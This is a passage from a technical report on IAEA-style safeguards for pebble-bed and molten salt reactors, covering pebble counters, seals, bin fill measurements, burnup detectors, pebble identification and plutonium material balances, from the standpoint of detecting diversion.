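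Misusing the reactor would involve fewer pebbles. A state might feed in pebbles designed to produce plutonium, and Boyer and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20,000 of these would yield a significant quantity. Forsberg and Moses (2009) write in *Safeguards Challenges for Pebble-Bed Reactors Designed by People's Republic of China* that this method would leave traces. The special pebbles would absorb neutrons without supplying much power, so the operator would need more fresh fuel or a higher enrichment to keep the reactor running. Inspectors would have to look for these changes in the fuel records and check what kind of pebble passes each counter.

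### Counters, seals and cameras

J. Slabber of PBMR (Pty) Ltd proposed keeping an unbroken record of all pebble movements. Flow monitors would count pebbles as they entered the core, left it and went into storage, while seals and cameras would cover the hatches, bins and other exits. The approach resembles safeguards at a CANDU reactor.

The IAEA requires two independent safeguards devices on every plausible diversion path from a core that inspectors cannot easily reach. The two devices must not be able to fail in the same way or be vulnerable to the same kind of tampering. Slabber's plan appears to meet this rule. Durst, Beddingfield and colleagues (2009) call it robust in *Nuclear Safeguards Considerations for the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor (PBMR)*, a study by a team from several American laboratories. The IAEA's draft approach at the time also relied on counting.

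Small counting errors would not by themselves defeat the plan. The reactor discharges about 46,000 spent pebbles in the three months between inspections, which is less than a significant quantity on any of the estimates above. The counters would register 6.2 million pebbles over the 34 years it takes to fill all ten bins. A counter that always missed one pebble in a thousand would be off by 6,200 over that time, or roughly a tenth of a significant quantity. The error would have to stay near 1% for decades to hide a full significant quantity.

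Durst and colleagues were more worried about the limits of the counters. The two systems do not fully back each other up. Inspectors would still have the count if the cameras failed, but if the counters failed, the cameras might show only that nobody had opened a hatch, not whether fuel, graphite or special target pebbles had gone down a particular pipe. The plan also included no independent measurement to confirm that pebbles in the spent fuel bins were spent fuel. In 2009, nobody had yet demonstrated that a flow monitor could reliably handle thousands of pebbles and tell the different kinds apart.

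### What happens if the record breaks

If seals or cameras fail at a light-water reactor, inspectors can check the core again at the next refuelling. They would have no such opportunity at a PBMR. Durst and colleagues warn that if the IAEA lost its record of the pebbles and could not restore it, the plant might miss the agency's detection goals for the rest of its working life. The agency could not then confirm that no material had left during the gap, and its annual safeguards report would reflect this.

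All the equipment could fail together, for example if both the main and emergency power supplies were lost. Durst and colleagues consider this improbable but note that the IAEA had already lost continuity of knowledge at Monju, a Japanese fast reactor whose fuel is also hard to reach.

How serious a gap in monitoring is depends on which equipment kept working. If only the counters stopped for a week, about 3,500 spent pebbles would pass uncounted, containing less than half a kilogram of plutonium in total. Intact seals on the bins and hatches would limit the possible loss to roughly the pebbles that moved during that week. If the seals and cameras failed as well, inspectors could no longer rule out removals from the bins, which could hold several million pebbles late in the plant's life. They would have to verify the whole stock again.

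Inspectors would have to rely on indirect evidence for the core. Durst and colleagues suggest taking sample pebbles through the examination cell, checking the reactor's power at known control rod settings, or using radiation detectors outside the vessel to estimate the height of the fuel. They concede that it would still be hard to determine how much fuel is in the core with any of these methods.

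### Adding a bulk measurement

Boyer, Durst and their colleagues proposed a new safeguards category, the "bulk-fuel reactor". Inspectors would still count pebbles, but they would also measure the stock as they do at a fuel factory, and accept a small amount of material unaccounted for (MUF). For fresh fuel, they would count and weigh drums and test some with a neutron detector. For spent fuel, they would measure how full each bin was.

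PBMR (Pty) Ltd had planned a tube running the full height of each spent fuel bin. Inspectors could lower a radiation detector through the tube to find the fuel level, then work out the volume of fuel and the number of pebbles. Durst and colleagues wanted similar tubes in the bins for graphite, broken fuel and partly used fuel, because an operator might hide spent pebbles there.

A fill measurement works well on a single bin. The 52,000 pebbles in Idaho's significant quantity are 28% of a year's discharge and 8% of a full bin. If the bin were 10 metres deep, removing them would lower the fuel by more than 80 cm. An operator could restore the level with graphite pebbles, so inspectors would also need to measure radiation at every depth. Forsberg and Moses expected this to work better with pebbles than with ordinary spent fuel. The pebbles in a bin have nearly the same burnup, so their radiation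 should be even, and carbon blocks less of it than metal-clad fuel does. A patch of dummy pebbles should show up as an irregularity. They recommended studying whether the method was feasible.

The difficulty grows as the bins fill up. The table shows what a 1% error in the number of pebbles means for different stocks.

| Stock measured | Pebbles | Error in pebbles | Error in plutonium (0.124–0.154 g per pebble) |
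|---|---|---|---|
| One year's discharge | 182,500 | 1,800 | 0.2–0.3 kg |
| One full bin | 620,000 | 6,200 | 0.8–1.0 kg |
| Ten full bins, separate random errors | 6.2 million | 19,600 | 2.4–3.0 kg |
| Ten full bins, the same error in each | 6.2 million | 62,000 | 7.7–9.5 kg |

If the errors in the ten bins are random, they partly cancel, and the total error is close to the 2.4 kg limit for reliably detecting a loss of 8 kg. If every bin has the same error, the total is about one significant quantity, slightly less using Oak Ridge's plutonium figure and more using Idaho's.

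A shared error is quite likely, because inspectors would probably assume the same packing density (the share of a bin's volume that pebbles fill) for every bin. Moses and Ehinger use a packing density of 50% for small containers and up to 64% for a large one. If inspectors assumed 64% and the true density was 63%, they would overestimate the number of pebbles in each bin by about 1.6%.

With a 1% error common to all ten bins, inspectors could reliably detect a loss only if it reached about 205,000 pebbles, which contain at least 25 kg of plutonium. The IAEA's criteria for this type of reactor asked for only a 50% chance of detection, but even at that standard, and with a 5% false alarm rate, the loss would have to reach about 102,000 pebbles. Inspectors could avoid much of this problem by sealing each bin when it was full, since they would not need to measure it again while the seals held.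 The error matters most if the seals fail, because that is when inspectors most need the bulk measurement.

### Do two measurements reduce the error?

Boyer and colleagues say that inspectors should combine the counting error and the bulk error "in quadrature", and that the total MUF will then be lower than with either method alone. As stated, this is wrong. Adding errors in quadrature means combining them as in the formula for sigma-MUF, and the result is always larger than either error. If the count and the bulk measurement each have an error of 10,000 pebbles, the sum is:

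√(10,000² + 10,000²) ≈ 14,100 pebbles

Boyer and colleagues may have had a weighted average in mind. When inspectors have two independent estimates of the same stock, they can average them and give more weight to the more precise one. The error of that average does shrink:

1 / (combined error)² = 1 / (counting error)² + 1 / (bulk error)²

If each method has an error of 10,000 pebbles, the combined estimate has an error of about 7,100. Combining them helps little when one method is much less accurate than the other, and Boyer and colleagues expected the bulk measurement to be less accurate than the count. If the count has an error of 6,000 pebbles and the bulk measurement 20,000, the combined estimate has an error of about 5,700, hardly better than the count alone.

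An average is also unsuitable for detecting a diversion. The counters show how many pebbles should be in the bins, and the fill measurement shows how many are there. If someone has removed fuel, the two figures should differ, and averaging them would hide part of the loss. Inspectors need the difference between the figures, and the errors do add in quadrature when one is subtracted from the other. In the example where each method has an error of 10,000 pebbles, the difference has an error of 14,100, so inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 47,000 pebbles. This is just below the lowest estimate of a significant quantity. Neither averaging nor subtracting reduces the uncertainty in plutonium per pebble, because the same computed figure is used with both the counters and the fill measurement.

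A stronger justification for the proposal than the statistical one is that inspectors who can measure the bins have a way to recover when the counters fail. Slabber's plan offered no proven way to do this. Recovery is less certain for the core. Boyer and colleagues write that the operator might have to shut down and empty the core once the accumulated MUF approached a significant quantity. Durst and colleagues, who included many of the same people, thought in the 2009 report that the IAEA would probably never ask for this and that no operator would agree to it.

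### Turning pebbles back into items

Kovacic and colleagues propose putting the pebbles in sealed containers and counting the containers. Fresh fuel would arrive in sealed drums of about 350 pebbles. The operator would put spent fuel in canisters of perhaps 2,000 pebbles each and probably weld them shut. The operator would report each container as a batch and record the number of pebbles in it as "pieces". Pebbles in the reactor would count as material in process, and the operator would calculate their number from what had gone in and come out.

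A canister could make spent pebbles countable as a single item, as a numbered fuel assembly already does for the pellets in a light-water reactor. Durst and colleagues point out that a pebble contains about as much uranium as one of those pellets. A reactor that discharged 500 pebbles a day would fill a 2,000-pebble canister every four days, or about 90 canisters a year. The pebbles containing one significant quantity of plutonium would fill between 26 and 35 canisters, depending on which estimate is right. Inspectors could count the canisters and check their seals, much as they do with dry casks of ordinary spent fuel.

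The container's contents still have to match its label, though. Oak Ridge's model puts the plutonium in a canister of 2,000 spent pebbles at 248.4 g, plus or minus 0.26 g. That margin appears to reflect only the variation between pebbles within the model, most of which averages out over 2,000 pebbles. Oak Ridge's model and the designer's target case differ by about 18 g per canister. Containers also don't help inspectors account for the 450,000 pebbles in the core, where they would still depend on counters, or for pebbles moving the short distance from the core to the canister.

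The Oak Ridge study concerns American rules against theft, which are much stricter about small losses. The United States places uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% in a middle category of strategic importance, and fuel plants in that category must be able to detect the loss of 200 g of plutonium or 300 g of uranium-235. Kovacic and colleagues calculate that these amounts correspond to about 1,600 spent pebbles or 350 fresh ones, roughly a container of either. They were not sure whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would apply these limits to a pebble-bed reactor or let it use the simpler rules for light-water reactors. Under either set of rules, the operator would accept the fuel factory's figures for sealed drums, but the IAEA would want to verify the drums itself or have its own seals on them.

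Whether a pebble-bed reactor is treated as an item facility or a bulk facility also affects how inspectors interpret a discrepancy. Durst and colleagues argue that the reactor cannot keep its material unaccounted for (MUF) at zero, as an item facility should, because millions of pebble movements will eventually produce some counting errors. A hundred missing spent pebbles contain only about 12 g of plutonium, which is too little to suggest a diversion to the IAEA. A national regulator has to be more concerned about missing pebbles, since even one spent pebble is radioactive enough to do serious harm if misused.

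People who accept a mixed approach still divide the plant differently. Miao's *High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactor with Pebble Fuel*, a China Institute of Atomic Energy contribution to an IAEA symposium, describes the fuel as bulk during delivery, storage and shipment and as items inside the reactor. Kovacic and colleagues instead treat the containers as items and the reactor as a process. Miao expects damaged pebbles and faulty counters to put the accounts out of balance after some time, and calls for rules on when to correct the accounts. Boyer and colleagues wanted something similar, though they used different labels.

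### Experience at operating reactors

Germany was the first country to face the problem. It ran a small experimental pebble-bed reactor, the AVR, from 1967 to 1988, and in the 1980s the much larger THTR-300, with about 670,000 pebbles in its core. *Safeguards-system for pebble bed reactors*, a conference paper from the nuclear research centre at Jülich, describes a plan for the THTR-300 much like Slabber's. Automatic counters would record pebbles entering and leaving the core, and the building would give them no other way in or out. Another German proposal, by a specialist named Bueker, would account for fresh fuel in drums of 1,000 pebbles. Durst and colleagues found this more practical than counting every pebble, but they noted that inspectors might not notice special target pebbles inside a drum.

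Fresh fuel needed closer attention at the THTR-300 than it would have at the PBMR. Each THTR-300 pebble contained thorium and highly enriched uranium, with 0.96 g of uranium-235. About 26,000 fresh pebbles would have made a significant quantity, and the timeliness goal for fresh highly enriched uranium is one month, compared with a year for the PBMR's fresh fuel.

China's HTR-10, a 10-megawatt test reactor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, provides some direct evidence of how well pebble counters work. Durst and colleagues reported in 2009 that the reactor was under IAEA safeguards, but that inspectors had so far only counted the fresh fuel and checked its enrichment. The reactor had not yet discharged any spent fuel. Its operators said they did not know the exact number of pebbles in the core because their duplicate counters gave slightly different totals. Durst and colleagues concluded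 that continuity of knowledge was essentially already lost.

That conclusion is too strong for HTR-10 itself. Its core contained about 28,000 pebbles, and even at full burnup, with 0.08 g of plutonium in each, they would hold only about 2.2 kg, less than a third of a significant quantity. A small disagreement between counters therefore could not conceal a significant diversion. The disagreement does show that an exact count is hard to maintain even with a small core, and that a plant with sixteen times as many pebbles needs a rule for handling discrepancies.

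The larger Chinese plant, HTR-PM, has two reactors of 250 megawatts thermal each and began commercial operation in December 2023. Miao writes that China offered a modular pebble-bed plant, evidently this one, for IAEA safeguards before it was commissioned. The IAEA does not have to take up such an offer from China or any other nuclear-weapon state.

Accounting is more complicated when several reactors share fuelling and defuelling systems, as in a design Forsberg and Moses describe. Durst expects each reactor normally to have its own material balance area, but if pebbles from two cores go into the same bin, inspectors cannot tell from measuring the bin which core is short. They would need counters on each branch of the pipework, or would have to draw up one balance for the whole plant.

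In the United States, Dow and the reactor company X-energy plan to build four helium-cooled Xe-100 reactors at Seadrift, Texas, each with a thermal power of 200 megawatts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has granted a construction permit for Hermes, a 35-megawatt test reactor from Kairos Power that cools its pebbles with molten fluoride salt. The fuel in Hermes stays inside the solid pebbles, so inspectors could still count them. Oak Ridge has worked with X-energy and Kairos on accounting systems that would satisfy the Commission. The IAEA does not have to inspect these reactors either. A company that wants to sell pebble-bed reactors to countries without nuclear weapons will need counters, seals and bin measurements that the IAEA accepts, and it would be cheaper to build them into the first plants than to add them later.

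## Can a single pebble be measured or recognised as it leaves the core?

The operator of a pebble-bed reactor needs a system that measures the burnup of every pebble leaving the core, because the fuel-handling machine must either send each one back or discard it. Discarding a pebble too early wastes fuel, but returning it too often risks mechanical failure, since heat, wear and radiation weaken it with each pass.

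Inspectors want the burnup readings too. At a light-water reactor, the plutonium in spent fuel is calculated but not routinely measured. A pebble-bed reactor the size of the PBMR would produce about 20,000 burnup readings a week. *Statistical Approaches for Pebble Bed Reactor Operations and Safeguards*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposes comparing such readings with the reactor model's predictions to validate the declared values and check that the reactor is running as expected. The readings could also expose pebbles that do not belong, because a graphite dummy would contain almost no fission products and a target pebble for making plutonium should contain fewer than a fuel pebble with the same history.

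### From gamma rays to burnup

Most designs look for caesium-137, a fission product with a half-life of 30 years. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 yield nearly the same amount of it per fission, so the caesium in a pebble shows how many fissions have taken place. Xia (2025) set out the calculation in a presentation at an IAEA meeting:

burnup = (caesium-137 activity × decay correction × energy per fission) ÷ (decay constant × fission yield × mass of heavy metal)

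Dividing the activity by the decay constant gives the number of caesium atoms. Dividing that by the fission yield, the share of fissions that produce caesium-137, gives the number of fissions.

The detector has to pick out caesium's 662 keV gamma rays. This is fairly easy with ordinary spent fuel, which has usually cooled for five to ten years before its burnup is measured. *Burnup Monitoring for Pebble Bed Reactor Systems* (McElroy, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a pebble reaches the detector after cooling for only 100 to 200 hours. The dose rate at its surface may reach 10 sieverts an hour, enough to give a person a fatal dose within an hour, while a typical germanium detector saturates at a few tens of microsieverts an hour.

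Short-lived fission products also emit gamma rays close to the caesium line. *Burnup Measurement Using Bent Crystal Diffraction Spectrometers for Pebble Bed Reactors* (Kolaja, Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) lists niobium-97 at 658 keV, cerium-143 at 665 keV and iodine-132 at 668 keV. A germanium detector can separate lines about 3 keV apart, but cadmium zinc telluride detectors, which do not need liquid nitrogen, cannot separate them well enough. The system also has to work fast, because a PBMR would discharge a pebble every 30 seconds, and Kolaja and colleagues give 22.5 seconds for a generic design published by Kairos Power.

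Designers can protect the detector by moving it away from the pebble and letting the gamma rays through a narrow hole in thick shielding. Kovacic and colleagues simulated a detector one metre away, behind an inch of steel and a hole half a millimetre wide. They expected to measure the caesium line to 2.5% in 30 seconds. McElroy and colleagues put the detector six metres away behind a 4 mm hole and expected about 2%. Another simulation study, *Monte Carlo studies on the burnup measurement*, recovered the caesium activity to 3% despite the interfering lines.

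If the pebble is slightly off the axis of the hole, fewer gamma rays reach the detector and the burnup appears too low. Wang, Chen and colleagues in China studied this systematic error by shifting the elevator that holds the pebble (*Error Analysis and Experimental Research of HTR-10 Burnup Measurement System*, 2013). Neutrons from the reactor also damage germanium detectors, and McElroy and colleagues warn that a poorly shielded one might need replacing several times a year.

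The operators of the HTR-10 have nevertheless used a gamma-ray system for years. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked its readings by taking three irradiated pebbles apart and analysing the fuel particles. Such checks can reveal errors that nobody thought to include in a simulation, but three pebbles are a small sample.

Operators could avoid some alignment errors by comparing caesium-137 with caesium-134, since gamma rays from both pass through the same hole. Hu, Hartanto and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma and Neutron Measurement and Modeling of Irradiated TRISO Fuel*, found that the ratio followed burnup in most of their samples. These included single fuel particles that had cooled for three or twelve years, long enough for the troublesome short-lived products to decay. Kovacic and colleagues prefer caesium-137 alone, because the amount of caesium-134 also depends on the pebble's path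 through the core and the power it produced there.

### Neutron counters and bent crystals

Neutrons are a more sensitive measure of burnup. They come mainly from curium, which builds up steeply as fuel burns. In McElroy and colleagues' simulation, a counter registered about 4 neutrons a second from a pebble after one pass and 1,254 after seven. The count rose about 300-fold, while burnup rose less than fivefold. The simulation assumed a low background, which an instrument near a running reactor would not have.

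The Oak Ridge team tried a small neutron counter on irradiated TRISO fuel in a hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive material. They expected about 30 counts a second from the fuel, but spent fuel rods stored in the same cell produced 2,200, so they could not obtain reliable data. They conclude in their report that neutron methods could work in as little as 30 seconds, but elsewhere in it they call passive neutron measurement of single pebbles impractical. The hot-cell result supports the more cautious view, at least until someone tests a well-shielded counter.

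A third method sends pulses of neutrons into the pebble and counts the neutrons from the fissions they cause. This would measure the uranium-235 and plutonium-239 directly, and could distinguish two pebbles with the same burnup but different original enrichments. McElroy and colleagues have only simulated the method for pebbles, and the operator would have to run a neutron generator beside the reactor's fuel pipes.

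Kolaja and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose removing most of the unwanted gamma rays before they reach the detector. A crystal deflects gamma rays at an angle that depends on their energy. A detector placed at the right angle receives only a narrow band of energies around the chosen line, and bending the crystal lets more of that band through. The crystals in their design are up to 1.6 metres long and stand 3.5 metres from both the pebble and the detector.

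The bent-crystal study used 15,744 simulated pebbles from the generic Kairos design. It simulated a 20-second measurement of five nuclides in each pebble and trained a machine-learning model to estimate the pebble's history. The model explained 99.5% of the variation in burnup between pebbles (an R² of 0.995), but that figure is high partly because burnup varies widely between a pebble's first pass and its last. The average error of 2.3% is more informative, and it is no better than the precision Oak Ridge expects from germanium alone. The advantage of the bent crystal is that pebbles need less cooling time before measurement, 36 hours in this study.

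Measuring neptunium-239, which decays into plutonium-239 with a half-life of 2.4 days, could also help inspectors. A pebble with a lot of neptunium but little caesium has recently made plutonium without producing much power, as a target pebble would. Measuring caesium alone might not distinguish a target pebble from a fuel pebble on its first pass through the core.

The Berkeley test used only simulated data, and the training and test data came from the same simulation of a reactor running steadily at full power. A state that misused a reactor might run it under conditions missing from the training data.

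### What burnup says about plutonium

Even a perfect burnup reading leaves some doubt about how much plutonium a pebble contains. Kovacic and colleagues modelled pebbles individually, giving each one a different path, speed and power history in the PBMR core. About 76% reached the discharge burnup on their sixth pass, 18% on their fifth and 6% on their seventh. The average amount of plutonium-239 rose from 36 mg after one pass to 53 mg after three. Between the third and sixth passes, burnup rose from about 53 to 88 gigawatt-days per tonne (GWd/t), but plutonium-239 rose by only 1 mg because the pebbles burned it almost as fast as they made it.

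The Berkeley study supports this. Its model predicted plutonium-239 with an R² of only 0.886 and an average error of about 5%. When Kolaja and colleagues gave the model the exact amounts of the five nuclides, the R² rose only to 0.888, so a better spectrometer would hardly help. Total plutonium, which the IAEA counts towards a significant quantity, keeps rising because heavier isotopes accumulate. But inspectors would still need a computer model to calculate plutonium from burnup. Oak Ridge's and the PBMR designer's plutonium figures differ by 8% at nearly the same burnup, so inspectors could not tell from a caesium reading which is right.

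Plutonium's X-rays might settle such questions. Gamma rays from the fission products make uranium and plutonium in the pebble emit X-rays at characteristic energies, and the relative intensities of these X-rays show how much plutonium there is relative to uranium. *NDA Characterization of TRISO Burnup* reports a strong correlation between this ratio and burnup in irradiated test fuel. McElroy and colleagues note that the method has worked on fuel cooled for about three years, but only with long measurements.

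Oak Ridge and its partners are now testing fuel soon after irradiation. *Gamma Spectroscopy Signatures of Irradiated Solid-Form TRISO Fuel* (2026) describes a search for gamma-ray and X-ray ratios that vary with the plutonium content. Goetz (2026), in *Recommendations to Improve Burnup Measurement System (BUMS)*, describes the experiments, which use small plutonium samples and previously irradiated TRISO particles. The team irradiates them in a research reactor and, within about 30 seconds, moves them to a microcalorimeter, a very precise detector that senses the heat from each photon. After 90 minutes, two germanium detectors measure pairs of gamma rays from the same decay for up to 200 hours.

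Counting only paired gamma rays removes much of the background. For silver-110m in one TRISO particle, Goetz reports a 450-fold improvement over ordinary counting. The method cannot improve the measurement of the main burnup line in the same way, because caesium-137 normally emits only one gamma ray per decay, but it could make other nuclides usable. By April 2026 the team had completed one irradiation with both instruments and was still analysing the data. It had not yet measured a whole, freshly discharged pebble.

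### Errors near the burnup limit

Kovacic and colleagues calculated how often a burnup system would sort pebbles wrongly. They set the maximum burnup at 100 GWd/t, and in their model one more pass added at most 16.8 GWd/t, so any pebble above 83.2 GWd/t should leave the reactor. They assumed a measurement error of 2.5%, because nobody had established the real figure, and simulated the sorting 10,000 times.

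| Measured burnup at which the machine discards a pebble (GWd/t) | Average burnup at discharge (GWd/t) | Readings below 83.2 that wrongly discard | Readings above 83.2 that wrongly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.0 | 90.2 | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 83.2 | 88.7 | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| 81.2 | 87.2 | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 79.3 | 85.5 | 6.2% | 0.2% |

These are error rates per reading. A typical pebble passes the detector about five times before it reaches 83.2 GWd/t, so a 1.1% error rate means roughly 5% of pebbles would leave early. A wrongly returned pebble would usually stay below 100 GWd/t, since few pebbles gain the full 16.8 GWd/t on their last pass. *Statistical Burnup Distribution of Moving Pebbles in the High-Temperature Reactor HTR-PM* reports a similar conclusion for the Chinese plant, based on 3,000 simulated pebble histories.

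Sorting errors affect fuel costs and safety margins more than safeguards. False alarms would be a serious problem for an inspector, who has to find an abnormal pebble among normal ones. With 2,900 readings a day, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about three alarms daily. Readings are also harder to interpret when the fuel may not be what the operator declared. The machine-learning model in *Prototyping of a Machine Learning-Based Burnup Measurement Capability* (2025) had a typical error below 5 GWd/t when given the enrichment and below 9 GWd/t without it.

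Inspectors would do better to examine large groups of readings. Kovacic and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test, which checks whether the measured and predicted caesium readings could come from the same distribution. By the estimate Boyer and colleagues cite, 20,000 target pebbles would be enough for a significant quantity. If a state irradiated that many in a year and each passed the detector once, they would make up about 2% of the readings, so the test would have to detect a change of that size.

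Kovacic and colleagues also suggest that operators adjust the reactor model or recalibrate the detector when the model's predictions don't match the detector's readings. That makes sense for running a plant, but an adjustment could hide a real discrepancy. Inspectors would need to see the original readings and the reason for each change.

### Recognising an individual pebble

If inspectors could identify each pebble, they could recover from a gap in their records by checking pebbles against a library as they came out of the core. A number on the surface would wear off and be easy to copy. *Rotation-invariant Rapid TRISO-Fueled Pebble Identification Based on Feature Matching* (Fang and Di Fulvio, 2023) reviews two earlier proposals for internal markers. One would add rare earth oxides to the uranium, but inspectors could read this tag only by destroying the pebble. The other would scatter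 zirconia particles through the pebble and find them by ultrasound, but a few of them would be hard to pick out among thousands of fuel particles.

Argonne National Laboratory and Texas A&M University also began with embedded features and ultrasound. In *Imaging Techniques for Pebble Accountancy in Pebble Bed Reactors*, Gariazzo, Chirayath and colleagues (2024) explain that the scanner needed a liquid or similar medium to carry the sound into the pebble, but reactor designers asked for a dry method. So the team turned to heat imaging and eddy currents. In an eddy-current scan, a coil induces small electric currents in the graphite, and cracks or cavities disturb them.

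Industry then told the team that changing the way fuel is made was not feasible, so they looked for natural flaws instead. In *Pebble Bed Reactor Fuel Monitoring with Eddy Current Imaging*, Elmer, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2025) scanned unfuelled graphite pebbles supplied by Kairos. They detected cracks, dents and drilled cavities up to 5 mm below the surface. They could also distinguish solid pebbles from ones with a layer of imitation fuel particles, which they think was probably due to differences in heat treatment. They calculate that commercial equipment could scan about eight pebbles a second, if a machine could move the pebbles that fast.

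Elmer and colleagues did not test whether a scan could match a pebble to its own earlier image. More than 80% of their pebbles had vertical cracks near the same band around the middle, probably from manufacturing, so these cracks would do little to tell pebbles apart. New cracks formed in the reactor would also change a pebble's pattern between passes, though they might help an operator estimate how long the pebble had been in use. That is closer to the team's original aim of sorting pebbles into batches.

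Fang and Di Fulvio, at the University of Illinois, use the fuel particles themselves. A pebble contains about 10,000 of them in random positions, which an X-ray scanner can map in three dimensions. Matching takes two steps:

1. The program takes a few hundred particles near the surface and describes their pattern by a set of numbers that stay the same however the pebble is turned. It compares these numbers with a library of 100,000 pebbles and keeps the 100 closest.
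2. It rotates each of the 100 candidates until its particles line up as well as possible with those in the scan. It accepts the best match if the remaining mismatch is small enough.

An earlier neural network by other researchers failed when a pebble had turned by more than 2.5 degrees, so it is useless for pebbles that roll out of a core. The Illinois program correctly identified every randomly turned pebble, even with position errors of 1.5 mm and up to 30% of particles missing or falsely detected. The pebbles were all simulated and already in the library. The full procedure was tested 10,000 times at each noise level. If the true error rate were 1 in 10,000, that many tests would still produce no errors more than a third of the time. At a PBMR, that rate would mean about two wrong identifications a week. The PBMR's core also holds more than four times as many pebbles as the library.

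The team tested the scanner on a plastic sample containing about 2,000 tungsten carbide beads. It located the beads to within half a millimetre, with at most 10% missing or false. The fastest scan would take 16 seconds, so the method could keep up with a pebble every 30 seconds if computers processed several scans in parallel.

The main unknown is whether irradiated pebbles can be identified this way. The particles sit in solid graphite, and the program tolerates small shifts in their positions, so the pattern may well survive irradiation. But Fang and Di Fulvio warn that gamma rays from spent fuel could saturate the X-ray detector, making the pattern harder to read, and suggest imaging with neutrons instead. *Neutron and x-ray computed tomography* (2025) combined both kinds of image for a small TRISO fuel cylinder made with natural uranium, which is much easier to scan than a pebble fresh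 from the core. At Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, Stringer, van der Ende and Anghel (2023), in *Towards Identification of TRISO Pebbles*, are training neural networks to recognise the particle pattern in ordinary X-ray images.

### Using the operator's instrument

A burnup system needs thick shielding, a precisely aligned opening and a place in the pebble's path, so the IAEA would probably have to share the operator's system. A state could then try to deceive inspectors by altering the readings, the calibration or the software. Inspectors would also need more detailed output than an operator does. Thermo Fisher Scientific's product page *Fuel Burn-Up Measurement System* describes equipment designed for the PBMR that classifies each sphere as graphite, used fuel or spent fuel. Inspectors would want the full gamma-ray spectrum behind each classification.

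Data authentication would address part of the problem. Electronics inside a sealed enclosure could digitally sign each spectrum before it reached the operator's computer, and any later change would invalidate the signature. The IAEA would receive its own copy, much as Garrett and colleagues suggest for fuel counters, and could calculate the burnup with its own software.

A valid signature shows that the data came from the detector unchanged, but not that the detector was measuring the declared pebble. Inspectors would also have to secure the opening in the shielding and the pipe in front of it, test the detector with their own radioactive source, and match the time of each spectrum to the pebble counters. The short-lived fission products that complicate the operator's measurement would help inspectors, because a stored caesium source could not reproduce the gamma rays of fuel that had just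 left a running reactor.

Maintenance would create regular gaps in this protection. If neutron damage forced the operator to replace the detector several times a year, someone would have to open the enclosure each time, and inspectors would have to attend or test the new detector afterwards. A second detector, possibly owned by the IAEA, could keep recording during the work, but the plant's designers would need to leave room for it in the shielding.

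A library of pebble patterns would need similar protection. If the operator scanned the fresh fuel and kept the only copy of the scans, a state could enter a substitute pebble under a genuine pebble's number. Inspectors would have to hold their own copy and authenticate the first scan, either at the fuel factory or when the pebbles arrived at the reactor.

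## How accurately can the plutonium in a molten salt reactor be known?

In a liquid-fuelled molten salt reactor, the fuel is a hot liquid salt that contains uranium and also carries away the heat. A pump circulates it through the core, where fission heats it, and then through a heat exchanger. Unlike pebbles, the salt has no separate pieces that inspectors could count or recognise. They would have to measure the plutonium, as they do at a reprocessing plant, but in a running reactor the amount keeps changing even when nothing enters or leaves.

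An accuracy calculated for one molten salt reactor may not hold for another, because designs differ in their salts and fuels. Most slow-neutron reactors would use fluoride salts, while some newer fast-neutron designs use chlorides (Hogue and Dion, 2021, *Safeguards Material Control and Accountancy Considerations for Molten Salt Reactors*). *Safeguards Challenges for Molten Salt Reactors*, by Kovacic, Worrall and colleagues, lists designs that would burn enriched uranium, breed uranium-233 from thorium, or run on plutonium from spent fuel.

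The term "molten salt reactor" also covers reactors that use salt only as a coolant, such as Kairos Power's Hermes, which inspectors could treat like any other pebble-bed reactor. A few designs keep liquid fuel in separate assemblies, which inspectors could count, but fuel that circulates is harder to account for.

### An inventory that changes by itself

Fresh fuel salt normally arrives as a solid, in containers that inspectors can count. The operator melts it at more than 500°C and feeds it into the reactor. Most designs start with little more fissile material than they need to keep running, so the operator adds more during operation.

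Inside the reactor, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, and thorium, if present, turns into uranium-233. Both products also undergo fission. Gases such as xenon and krypton leave the salt and pass into a treatment system. Metals such as molybdenum and ruthenium dissolve poorly and settle on pipes or in traps. Some designs would also separate fissile material chemically and return it to the core.

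Part of the fuel is always outside the core. Dion and Hogue list side streams, drain tanks and the off-gas system as places where it may collect. Salt can also remain (as "holdup") in a pump or heat exchanger that the operator later removes. Inspectors would have to include all this fuel in the material balance.

The plutonium builds up quickly. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Molten Salt Demonstration Reactor, a conceptual 750-megawatt (thermal) design, would contain more than 1,200 kg after eight years. That is an average of 150 kg a year, or one significant quantity about every 20 days.

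### The extra term in the balance

An ordinary material balance assumes that material stays the same unless someone moves it. A reactor's balance has to allow for what the reactor itself makes and consumes:

MUF = beginning inventory + receipts + calculated production − calculated consumption − shipments − ending inventory

Production and consumption come from a computer model, because no instrument measures them directly. For plutonium in a reactor that receives and ships none, the balance becomes:

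MUF = calculated increase − measured increase

Suppose inspectors measure 600 kg of plutonium in the salt, and three months later they measure 632 kg. The model predicted a rise of 40 kg, so 8 kg is unaccounted for. The state may have taken it, the model may have overestimated production by a quarter, or the second measurement may be 1.25% too low.

*Material Accountancy for Molten Salt Reactors* (Shoman and Higgins, 2023), a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, found that using the increase in plutonium gave much less uncertainty than comparing the measured and calculated totals. In the example, an instrument that always reads 1% high adds about 6 kg to each measurement, but only about 0.3 kg to the difference between them. A model error that stays the same from month to month cancels in a similar way.

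The advantage disappears for a slow diversion. If inspectors add up the balances for eight years, the intermediate measurements cancel, leaving the total calculated increase minus the total measured increase. For 1,200 kg of plutonium, a constant 4% error in the model is then 48 kg, or six significant quantities.

This version also cannot detect salt that is removed and not replaced. The measured and calculated plutonium both depend on the same figure for the total mass of salt, so both would fall together and the balance would show no loss. Shoman and Higgins therefore modelled losses in which other material replaced the missing salt. They assumed that instruments monitoring the salt would more easily reveal a removal without replacement. At the end of the demonstration reactor's fuel life, however, two-thirds of one per cent of the salt would contain 8 kg of plutonium, so the instruments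 would need to detect a loss that small.

### Sandia's nine simulated losses

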